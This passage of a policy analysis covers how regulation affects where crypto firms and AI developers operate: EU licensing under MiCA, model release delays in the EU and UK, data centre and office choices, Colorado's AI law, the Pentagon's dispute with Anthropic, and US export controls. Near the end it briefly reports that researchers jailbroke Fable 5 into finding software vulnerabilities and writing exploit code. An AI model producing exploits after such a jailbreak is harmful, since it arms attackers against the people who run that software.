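Malta and Cyprus issued 12% of the licences but have only about 1.5 million people between them, so some firms surely chose them for reasons other than local customers. But Germany issued more than twice as many as the two combined, even though MEXC describes the German regulator as thorough and slow. Many German firms were presumably there already and saw no reason to move. Licence counts could also understate how much business goes to places like Malta, which MEXC calls an "exchange magnet", because a single large exchange can serve more people than dozens of small brokers. Coincub found that in April only 14 of the licensed firms had permission to run a trading platform.

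Firmer evidence about how Malta handled at least one application comes from a review ESMA published in July 2025. The review found that the Maltese regulator had good expertise and cooperated well, but had not adequately dealt with some risks before granting the licence. One case can't show that Malta is lenient in general. Hogan Lovells says that firms looked for authorities they saw as more efficient or less demanding. An efficient authority may be just as strict, so not every choice of regulator is a search for weak rules.

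Regulators in Austria, France and Italy responded by threatening to stop certain firms from using their passports, and some national authorities became more cautious about granting any licences. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise crypto firms directly. Firms could then no longer choose their regulator, but ESMA doesn't yet have enough staff or money for the job. So far the passport has led to a dispute over who should supervise, with little sign that countries are lowering their standards to compete for firms.

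### Why miners moved and traders did not

Ease of moving is a poor guide on its own to who will leave. Traders could leave with a few clicks but mostly stayed, while miners shipped heavy equipment to other continents. Their choices depended on what the rule took from them and what they could keep by leaving. Most trading rules took little from traders. China's ban took away a miner's entire business, but miners lost no customers by leaving because the bitcoin network pays the same reward for a block mined in Texas as for one mined in Sichuan.

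Token sellers could register cheaply in Switzerland and still sell to most of the world, but American law could apply to them if they sold to Americans, so some excluded American buyers as a precaution. Under MiCA, a firm that leaves the EU gives up its European clients, so firms have mostly considered moving from one EU country to another.

Frontier developers selling in Europe are in much the same position under the AI Act, but they have less room to choose a regulator. The AI Office supervises their models directly, so a developer can't get a different regulator for its model by putting its European office in Malta instead of Germany. The mining case is closer to a decision about where to build new data centres, though a miner needs little beyond electricity, an internet connection and a government that won't shut the machines off.

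## Do AI developers hold models back from places with strict or unclear rules?

The EU's main AI rules apply to products sold there, wherever the developer is based, so a developer that dislikes them is more likely to withhold products than to close offices. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, and Meta's chatbots had reached the EU 18 months later than the US. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, arrived nine months late and in only eight member countries. These few well-known cases can't show how common delays are, or how many of them regulation caused.

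### How often models arrive late

The best count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when, and whether, each model reached the US, the EU and the UK.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that companies delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
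| The same figure for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model of the time | One, of 71 days | None |

About nine in ten releases therefore reached the EU as soon as they reached the US. The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. The one delay in that row was to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic launched in March 2024. Europeans waited 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app, while it was the top-ranked model in the world. But Anthropic opened its API, which software companies use to build on a model, to Europeans and Americans at the same time, so European companies could sell products based on Claude 3 Opus during the delay.

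The 11% measures only how often Europeans missed out. It counts a delay of a few weeks the same as a model that never arrived, and a minor model the same as the best one available. It also depends heavily on Meta. If Meta had made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, the EU rate for the other three companies would be only about 6%.

### How the researchers assigned causes

The report counts 68 delays and non-releases. That total seems to add the two markets together, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, so a model that was late in both counts twice. The researchers judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 cases. In nine others they blamed something else, such as a compute shortage, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three have no stated main cause.

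They describe these judgements as tentative, because they relied on public sources to find the most likely reason for each delay. Much of that public information comes from the companies themselves. A company may blame regulation because it wants lighter rules, or because that sounds better than admitting the product wasn't ready. But a company in talks with a regulator may prefer to say nothing about its legal worries. The true number could therefore be lower or higher than 56.

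Some delays also have two causes. Suppose a company has enough chips to serve only two thirds of its users at launch, so it delays release in the countries where the legal work will take longest. More chips would have prevented the delay, while lighter rules in those countries would have shifted it to others. The researchers allow for this by calling regulation the primary cause, though not necessarily the only one, but readers of the headline figure can easily miss the distinction.

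The dataset also doesn't cover any period before the rules took effect. The researchers found that the main regulatory barrier was data protection law, which in the EU means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR took effect in May 2018, a month before the dataset begins. American companies might have launched some products at home first even without the GDPR. A comparison with countries such as Japan or Brazil would help to show how often they do that.

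### The same law in the EU and the UK

The UK kept a similar version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but British and European regulators have applied it differently. Comparing the two is the closest thing available to a test of how clear rules affect where developers release models. A dispute over Meta's training data shows how the difference arose.

The GDPR lets a company use personal data only on certain legal grounds. The two that matter for training AI are consent, which people must give first, and legitimate interest, which lets the company go ahead if its reasons outweigh people's rights, usually with a way for them to object. In May 2024 Meta told its users that it would rely on legitimate interest to train its models on their Facebook and Instagram posts, some dating back to 2007. The privacy group noyb complained to 11 national authorities. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025)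 describes what followed, and Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2025) reports the outcome.

| Date | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Meta pauses its plan | Meta pauses its plan at the Irish regulator's request |
| September 2024 | Meta announces that it will go ahead | Still paused |
| December 2024 | | The board of national regulators issues an opinion but leaves each case to national authorities |
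| By June 2025 | | Meta has begun training, and a German court and the Irish regulator consider it lawful |

Meta waited about three months in the UK and most of a year in the EU, and in both places it ended up relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The EU's final answer was therefore about as permissive as the UK's but took much longer, which is good evidence that a slow answer can hold a company back even when the company can accept the eventual rule.

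Arnal blames the EU's enforcement system for the delay. Britain has one data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Arnal counts up to 46 in the EU and its closest neighbours, including 16 in the German states, and any of them might interpret the law differently. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot, the Italian authority banned it, while the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations.

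Waiting made sense for Meta because it could not easily have undone a mistake. A company that takes a product off the market still can't readily remove millions of people's posts from the model it trained. The Irish regulator asked the European board, among other things, whether unlawful training would affect the later use of a model. Until someone answered that question, training on European posts was the kind of irreversible investment that a firm should postpone under Pindyck's theory.

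The British response did not give Meta much legal certainty either. The ICO never formally approved Meta's plan and expected the company to keep demonstrating that it complied. It persuaded Meta to make it simpler for users to object and to give them longer to do so. Meta gained some confidence about what the regulator would tolerate, which is part of what clarity means to a firm, but the ICO may also simply have been more lenient.

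The GovAI researchers attribute the wider gap between 11% and 7% to slower clarification and more aggressive enforcement in the EU. Their report, too, does not separate the effect of clarity from that of stringency. Meta had particular reason to worry about enforcement. Arnal notes that the Irish authority was responsible for 87% of GDPR fines across the EU, according to its annual report for 2023, and that most of them fell on Meta.

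Language might also explain part of the gap, since a product that works only in English may be ready for London but not for Warsaw. But the gap is about 15 releases, and the researchers found non-regulatory causes in only nine cases across both markets. If they classified the cases correctly, these causes could not explain the whole gap. Market size is unlikely to explain it either, because the EU has more than six times as many people as the UK, and a company choosing on commercial grounds alone would usually want to launch there first.

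Delays have become less common. The researchers suggest this is because regulators clarified how the GDPR applies to language models, and because companies built up compliance teams and had more to gain from selling everywhere. They found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. The GDPR was still in force then, so its existence alone can't have caused the earlier delays. How regulators applied it and how well companies had prepared must also have mattered.

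### Earlier effects of the GDPR

Before most of these delays, Italy's data protection authority had already forced ChatGPT out of the country for about a month. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. About two weeks later the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained more about its use of data, gave people a way to object to their data being used for training and added an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

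The order was strict, but the dispute ended soon after the authority specified what it wanted. OpenAI kept the service running in the rest of the EU, where the same law applied. OpenAI was responding to one authority's enforcement, and seems to have considered the law itself an acceptable risk.

Economists have found larger effects of the GDPR on smaller firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because it is hard to predict which new apps will succeed, the missing ones probably included some that people would have valued. However, the law covered app makers anywhere if they had European users, so the researchers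 had no obvious unaffected group for comparison.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European technology start-ups with American ones. After the law took effect, weekly venture deals in Europe fell by about 18% relative to the American group, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. The study covered only the first few months, so the drop may include deals that investors were postponing until they knew how regulators would behave. American start-ups with European customers also had to follow the GDPR, which would make the measured difference smaller than the law's full effect.

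Like the GovAI report, these studies can't separate the effects of clarity and stringency, because the GDPR brought new duties and new uncertainty on the same day. They suggest that frontier developers' reactions don't reliably predict those of smaller companies, since fixed compliance costs burden small firms most.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU tried to give developers more clarity about the AI Act by publishing a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this gives them "more legal certainty" than other methods.

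If developers value clarity, they should be willing to accept the code's detailed commitments to get it, and most were. Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission named 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including those five and Anthropic.

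The signatures are imperfect evidence that companies want clarity, because signing also offered other benefits. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company might sign for those reasons alone. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, although Meta's refusal suggests that companies could resist the pressure.

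Meta said the code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. Joel Kaplan, its chief of global affairs, also complained that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, the opposite of what the Commission had promised. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among the signatories.

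Refusing to sign was not a first step towards leaving. Sixteen months later, Meta brought a major new product to the EU.

### Meta's Muse

Muse is a Meta AI agent that can read a user's email, book appointments and make purchases. It launched in the US on 8 September 2026, in the UK on 24 November and in the EU on 7 December, when Meta published *Meet Muse* (2026). After the US launch, British users waited 77 days and EU users waited 90. The EU launch came only 13 days after the UK launch, even though Meta had rejected the EU's code and the Commission could by then enforce the AI Act's rules on models.

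Regulation may not explain the whole wait. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, began talks with Meta weeks before the launch. Meta then changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had explained the company's data protection duties to it in advance (ICO, *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026).

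Meta released its Muse agent in stages around the world. Canada got it soon after the US, and Singapore, Mexico and Australia all got it before the UK. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse agents in the first six weeks, and that each agent runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud. The schedule may therefore have depended on the supply of chips and servers, and Meta may not have had enough in September to serve several hundred million Europeans. Public sources contain much more about the regulators than about Meta's spare capacity, so a researcher relying on them might well count Muse as another regulatory delay.

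British regulators had made their expectations clear to Meta. The CMA (2026) had issued guidance earlier in the year on how consumer law applies to AI agents. The ICO had also been pressing developers for changes, and Stan (2026) reported in October, in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, that ten of them had altered their data practices. The regulators wanted substantive changes, and Meta made some of them and launched.

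Any delay they caused may also have benefited users, and fairer terms are a small example of what users can gain. The consumer group BEUC and noyb argue that developers should build products that protect Europeans' safety and privacy. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI report, takes a compatible position and asks policymakers to treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

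### Has the AI Act delayed anything yet?

The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. Their data cover only the first ten months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and end before the Commission could enforce those duties.

No developer appears to have announced since August 2026 that it was withholding a model from the EU because of the Act. That is only four months, and the Commission may not have opened any serious case for much of that time. The first large fine, or the first order to take a model off the market, will be a better test. A developer could also give Europeans an older model without announcing it, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

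In 2026 developers have withheld some of their most capable models from the public in every country. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos went only to selected organisations. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its new model while the Commission was still asking for Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Most American companies lacked access to Mythos too, so its absence from the European market is weak evidence about the effect of European rules. Anthropic withdrew Fable, which had been widely available, because of an American export control.

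Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still cover models that a company never releases publicly. If regulators accept that reading, developers will have less to gain by holding models back.

The Act's effect on investment is even less certain. No published study seems to isolate it, and doing so would be difficult because investment in AI has boomed since the Act became law in 2024, and the EU has since postponed the duties that affect most start-ups. Researchers could compare funding for European start-ups that make high-risk products, such as recruitment software, with funding for those that make games or writing tools. If funding for the first group fell behind when the Act passed and recovered when the EU announced the delay, the Act would be a likely cause.

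Developers do sometimes hold models back from Europe, and data protection law is the most likely reason in most known cases. The dispute over Meta's training data is the strongest evidence that unclear rules contribute, because Meta went ahead in both the EU and the UK once regulators had indicated what they would accept. It is much harder to find a frontier developer that understood a European rule, decided it was too strict and gave up the market permanently.

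## Have AI rules changed where developers put offices and data centres?

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its data centre project in Britain. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), it said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Within days of the pause, OpenAI announced a larger London office. It has about 200 people in the city now, and the new office will open in 2027 with room for 544, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Anthropic, which also had about 200 people in London, announced the same month that it had found space for about 800.

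Something other than national law must explain at least one of OpenAI's decisions about offices and data centres in Britain. Both fell under the same law, but the number of desks, taken alone, would suggest that British rules attracted the company, and the number of data centres would suggest that they repelled it.

### What OpenAI paused

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, OpenAI had announced Stargate UK with the chip maker Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres. OpenAI committed only to "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, possibly rising to 31,000 later. The partners named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England, and in April nobody had applied for planning permission to expand it, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a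 key site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

A company that has half built a data centre needs a strong reason to stop, but OpenAI had spent almost nothing on this one and could return to it later, so pausing cost it little. In Pindyck's theory, even modest doubts about costs or rules justify waiting in that situation.

OpenAI did not say in its statement which regulation it meant. Computer Weekly identifies it as copyright. The British government had planned to let AI companies train on copyrighted works without permission, but musicians and other artists objected, and in late March it took a temporary position that did not give the companies open access to those works. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, complained that this left "everyone in limbo". British copyright policy was therefore both unfavourable to developers and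 unsettled when OpenAI paused about two weeks later.

The timing suggests that copyright played some part, but it seems unlikely to have been the deciding factor. The partners had designed Stargate UK to deploy OpenAI's technology, and running a finished model depends much less on copyright law than training one does. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely causes.

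Energy costs are a more convincing explanation. Readit, a construction news site, reports that electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If power cost $60 per megawatt-hour in the United States and four times that in Britain, electricity for the British site would cost about $158 million more a year. No likely change in copyright law would save a data centre operator that much.

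OpenAI was also reining in its spending plans before a stock market listing, according to Bloomberg Law. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, told Computer Weekly that the copyright and energy concerns were real but "unlikely to be the whole story". He cited the listing and reports of delays in similar American projects, and suggested that OpenAI might also be pressing the government for clearer support.

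Six months later Microsoft pulled out of a British data centre project because of electricity delays, not AI rules. It had agreed to be the main customer for a 50-megawatt Nscale site in Loughton, near London, due to open in early 2027. Grid officials then told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026).

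On this evidence, electricity and OpenAI's budget probably mattered most to Stargate UK, and copyright was a smaller worry that made waiting look more sensible. The case doesn't show that clearer rules would have got the data centre built.

### Why the offices grew anyway

Anthropic leased 158,000 square feet near Euston station, according to the property news service CoStar News (2026). OpenAI took about 77,000 square feet in nearby King's Cross, or roughly 140 square feet per person. At that density, Anthropic's building would hold about 1,100 people, so the company has probably left itself room to grow beyond 800.

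Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, gave three reasons for the expansion: large European companies were buying Anthropic's models, Britain had an exceptional pool of AI talent, and British institutions understood AI safety. Britain had also courted Anthropic during the company's legal dispute with the Trump administration. The choice of neighbourhood supports her point about talent, since Google DeepMind and other AI companies nearby compete for graduates of British universities.

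OpenAI praised London as the home of "our largest international research hub" in the same statement that announced the pause of Stargate UK, according to TechRound. It had grown from about 100 staff in Britain in July 2025 to about 200 in London by the following April, while the copyright dispute was going on. Researchers in London can train models on servers in Texas, so a company can put its offices near other researchers and its data centres where they can get cheap power and a grid connection. Britain has much more to offer as a place for offices than for data centres.

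Neither company said it was expanding in London because British AI rules were clear. Britain has no general AI law, and Holmes was asking for one to give companies clarity. The expansions do show that developers will hire hundreds of people in a country where an important legal question is unsettled, at least when they can do the work despite that uncertainty.

### California and New York

California and New York are the places to check whether strict rules drive frontier developers away. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, and none appears to have announced that it was shrinking its offices in either state because of these laws.

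A month after the governor signed New York's AI law, Anthropic was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet of office space in Manhattan, more than it already had there, according to people familiar with the search cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026). That would fit 1,250 to 2,250 people at about 200 square feet each, the ratio in its London lease. Anthropic declined to comment, and a search is weaker evidence than a signed lease, but a company planning to leave New York would not have been looking for that much space.

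During a boom, a developer's workforce in a state can grow even if the state's rules push some jobs elsewhere. Suppose a developer has 2,000 of its 2,500 employees in California one year and 3,000 of its 5,000 the next. Its Californian workforce has grown by half, but the state's share has fallen from 80% to 60%, and only 40% of the new jobs went there. A law could have caused that shift even if no office closed. Researchers would need headcounts by state over several years to detect it, and private companies rarely publish them.

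Even those figures would be weak evidence about the effect of regulation in general, because the two laws require little and a developer could not escape them just by moving. Under such laws, developers would probably stay where they are whether or not rules generally repel companies.

### Did Colorado's AI law drive out Palantir?

Opponents of state AI laws have a better example in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and health care. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 17 February 2026 Palantir, the largest listed company in the state, announced that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Palantir is not a frontier developer, but the data analysis software it sells to governments and companies uses AI.

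Complete Colorado's *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, attributes Palantir's move out of Colorado to the state's AI law. It quotes a sentence in Palantir's annual report that says the law "mirrors language and several provisions" of the EU AI Act, and presents this as the company's explanation for the move.

The sentence comes from a long section listing risks to the business, in a passage that also covers the EU AI Act and laws in California, Utah and Texas. Palantir warned investors there that complying with such laws "may be difficult, onerous, and costly", but did not mention moving. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in these sections, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so the mention shows that Palantir's lawyers had noticed the law but doesn't establish that the company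 left because of it.

Palantir also lists protests as a risk in the same report. Activists had repeatedly demonstrated at its Denver headquarters against its work for US immigration authorities and the Israeli military, most recently on 31 January. The company had named protests in its previous report too, but this time it added that responding to them might raise its costs, according to the Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm*. Palantir had faced similar protests in California before it moved to Denver in 2020. It did not answer the newspaper's questions about why it left Denver. A union organiser who had joined the Denver protests told CBS News that no single thing drove Palantir away, and named both the protests and the AI law as pressures.

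Moving would not have done much to escape the law either, since it covered any company doing business in Colorado.

It is also unclear how much of Palantir moved, because a new headquarters address is poor evidence of where people work, as with Kraken's move to Wyoming. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reported that the new address was at first a co-working space in the Miami suburb of Aventura. Governor Jared Polis believed that as many as 600 people worked directly or indirectly for Palantir in Colorado, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. Complete Colorado assumes 250 to 400 employees and estimates that they pay $1.8 million to $3 million a year in state income tax. The state would lose that money only if they left, and Palantir had not said how many would.

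### The warnings from Colorado's companies

More than 300 business leaders said that regulation was damaging Colorado's economy, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026). Dan Caruso, an investor who signed an open letter in April 2026, said the state's direction could hurt its ability to "attract and retain companies, capital, and talent" (Axios, *Colorado leaders warn of a "deteriorating" business climate*, 2026). Phil Weiser, the state attorney general, whose office would have enforced the state's AI law, said in August 2025 that the law could push businesses elsewhere (Marx, 2025).

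The figures behind the warnings are less persuasive. A chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies that had moved jobs out of Colorado or decided against locating there since 2019. Most of that period came before the legislature passed the AI law in 2024. The complaints also covered sick leave, pay transparency and environmental reviews. Blake Scholl, who told the Wall Street Journal "We might leave", runs a company that makes supersonic aircraft. Polis replied that far more companies were moving in than leaving. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, called the threats to leave "a scare tactic" and said the law would protect people from discriminatory systems.

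The law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn it, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as lighter. It drops several duties and focuses on telling people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, such as hiring. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

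A law can still deter companies before it takes effect, because they decide where to build based on what they expect. For two years, companies in Denver had to plan for a broad law that Colorado's governor had signed with misgivings and its attorney general wanted to change. Some probably hired elsewhere while they waited. That harm would be due as much to uncertainty as to the law's strictness. But nobody has measured it, and there is much stronger evidence that the warnings helped get the law replaced than that the law led any particular company to move.

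### Strict data rules may bring data centres in

Some rules can attract data centres because they are strict. Many countries restrict sending personal data abroad, often to protect privacy or keep the data out of reach of foreign governments. A bank that can't easily process its customers' records in another country may pay for computing at home, which creates demand for local data centres.

In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) studied 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 to see whether restrictions on data transfers affect where data centres are located. They used a language model to grade each country's main privacy law from 0 (no restrictions on transfers) to 6 (official approval required for every transfer). The EU's GDPR scores 4. A human reviewer graded 20 of the laws separately and agreed with the model on all of them.

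By 2024, 71 countries had adopted a law at least as strict as the GDPR. The study used difference-in-differences with many starting dates. It compared the change in the number of data centre sites opening each year after adoption with the change over the same period in countries that had not yet adopted such a law or never did. It left countries that had already adopted one out of the comparison group, because the law might still have been affecting how many sites opened there.

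| Countries | Extra data centre sites per year after a strict law | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | −1.2 to 2.6 |
| With more consumer-facing industries | 1.3 | 0.02 to 2.6 |
| With fewer consumer-facing industries | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.6 |
| With larger economies | 1.0 | −0.1 to 2.2 |

Countries with strict laws had opened about 3.2 sites a year on average before adopting them. Relative to that baseline, the estimate for all countries is an increase of 21%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of more than a third to a rise of about four fifths. The estimate is therefore almost no evidence on whether strict data laws attract data centres in general.

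Consumer-facing economies show an increase of about a third, with a margin of error that only just excludes zero. An increase there makes sense because shops and banks hold more personal data than mines do. However, the study divided the countries in several ways, so one division could look significant by chance. The difference between the more and less consumer-facing groups is also just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

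The paper's other checks are more reassuring. Countries that adopted strict laws were not gaining data centres unusually fast before they did so. Cryptocurrency mining sites, which handle no personal data but would benefit from cheap land or general subsidies, did not increase. Neighbouring countries did not lose data centres, although the test could not detect a shift over a longer distance, such as from the United States to Europe. The increase was larger where electricity was cheap, so a strict data law would probably attract fewer data centres to Britain than to Norway.

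Kässi and Lehdonvirta graded how strict rules were, not how clear, so their study is not evidence that clear rules attract investment. It does show that strict rules don't simply repel it. A strict law can reduce the total amount of computing that companies buy, as earlier studies of the GDPR found, and still lead them to locate more of it where the law applies. The study's main measure also counts sites regardless of size, so a small server hall counts as much as a vast AI campus.

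Frontier developers might respond to AI rules differently depending on what a data centre is for. One that runs a model for French hospitals may have to be in France or nearby if patients' records can't leave the area. A data centre that trains the next model doesn't have to be near customers, so a developer can put it wherever power is cheap and available soon.

### What developers say and what they do

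These cases are few, but they suggest a rough order of importance. For offices, skilled staff come first and nearby customers second, followed by a government and institutions the company wants to work with. For data centres, electricity prices and the grid connection date come first, followed by the developer's own finances, which companies rarely mention. AI and copyright rules come lower on both lists, except where a law effectively requires the computing to happen in the country.

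The reasons developers give for their location decisions are partly lobbying. In its statement about Stargate UK, OpenAI cited regulation and energy costs, which the British government can influence, but left out its own spending cuts, which the government can't. Anthropic gave up nothing by praising British institutions, and the praise may help it with officials it hopes to work with. Either company may have been sincere, but companies have long used threats to leave as a tactic. Colorado's legislators replaced their law without requiring proof that companies would leave.

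A signed lease is stronger evidence than a reason a company gives for its decision. A lease for 158,000 square feet commits a company to years of rent, whereas a company can mention a risk in a list without committing to anything. Outsiders can also confirm that a lease exists, but they can't confirm how much copyright law mattered to OpenAI's executives when they paused Stargate UK.

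## What happens when a government controls AI developers without settled rules?

If legal certainty helps a country keep its AI developers, the United States risked losing some in 2026. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the White House said it opposed regulating AI. Yet the government barred one leading developer from military work, forced it to withdraw its two best models, and approved another developer's customers one at a time. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described these as interventions in particular companies, with few published standards to explain them.

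### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Pentagon accepted those limits at first. In a new strategy in January 2026, the Pentagon told officials that all contracts must include a clause permitting "any lawful use" within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

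On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it for Pentagon work. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's services.

Anthropic had little reason to expect its designation, because the Pentagon had never designated an American company before. Rosen explains that officials had used the main statute against vendors linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. The Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids instead.

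Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims about the first statute. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, and called its reasoning an "empty invocation of national security", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one.

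The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's main argument, that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Although the statute refers to sabotage and manipulation, the majority held that a supplier need not have hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

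CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, complains that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. The ruling did establish that the Pentagon can treat openly stated contract terms as a security risk. But companies know less about when it will do so, and the use of a broad power without published criteria can be hard to predict even when the power itself is legally clear.

The two rulings did not settle the dispute. Lin's decision remained in effect and the appeals court delayed its own, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

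### Six weeks of changing policy

Policy on releasing new models changed even faster:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The White House calls off the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews, about three hours beforehand |
| 2 June | Trump issues a version of the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
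| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, and OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies approved by the government |
| 30 June | The department lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May was mild. Developers could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and let officials test it before release. The draft also stated that it created no licensing requirement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president on the morning of the ceremony. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing.

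Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an order, officials would get access to models through back channels, "on terms set case by case". A week later, Trump issued an order that let developers offer the government up to 30 days of early access, according to Fortune (2026). The order didn't prevent what they had feared, because the Commerce Department used a different power ten days later.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

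Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. The Commerce Department's directive arrived three days after the launch. It covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut them all off. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

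The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into bypassing their safeguards. Their concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The White House also worried about China gaining access, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm.

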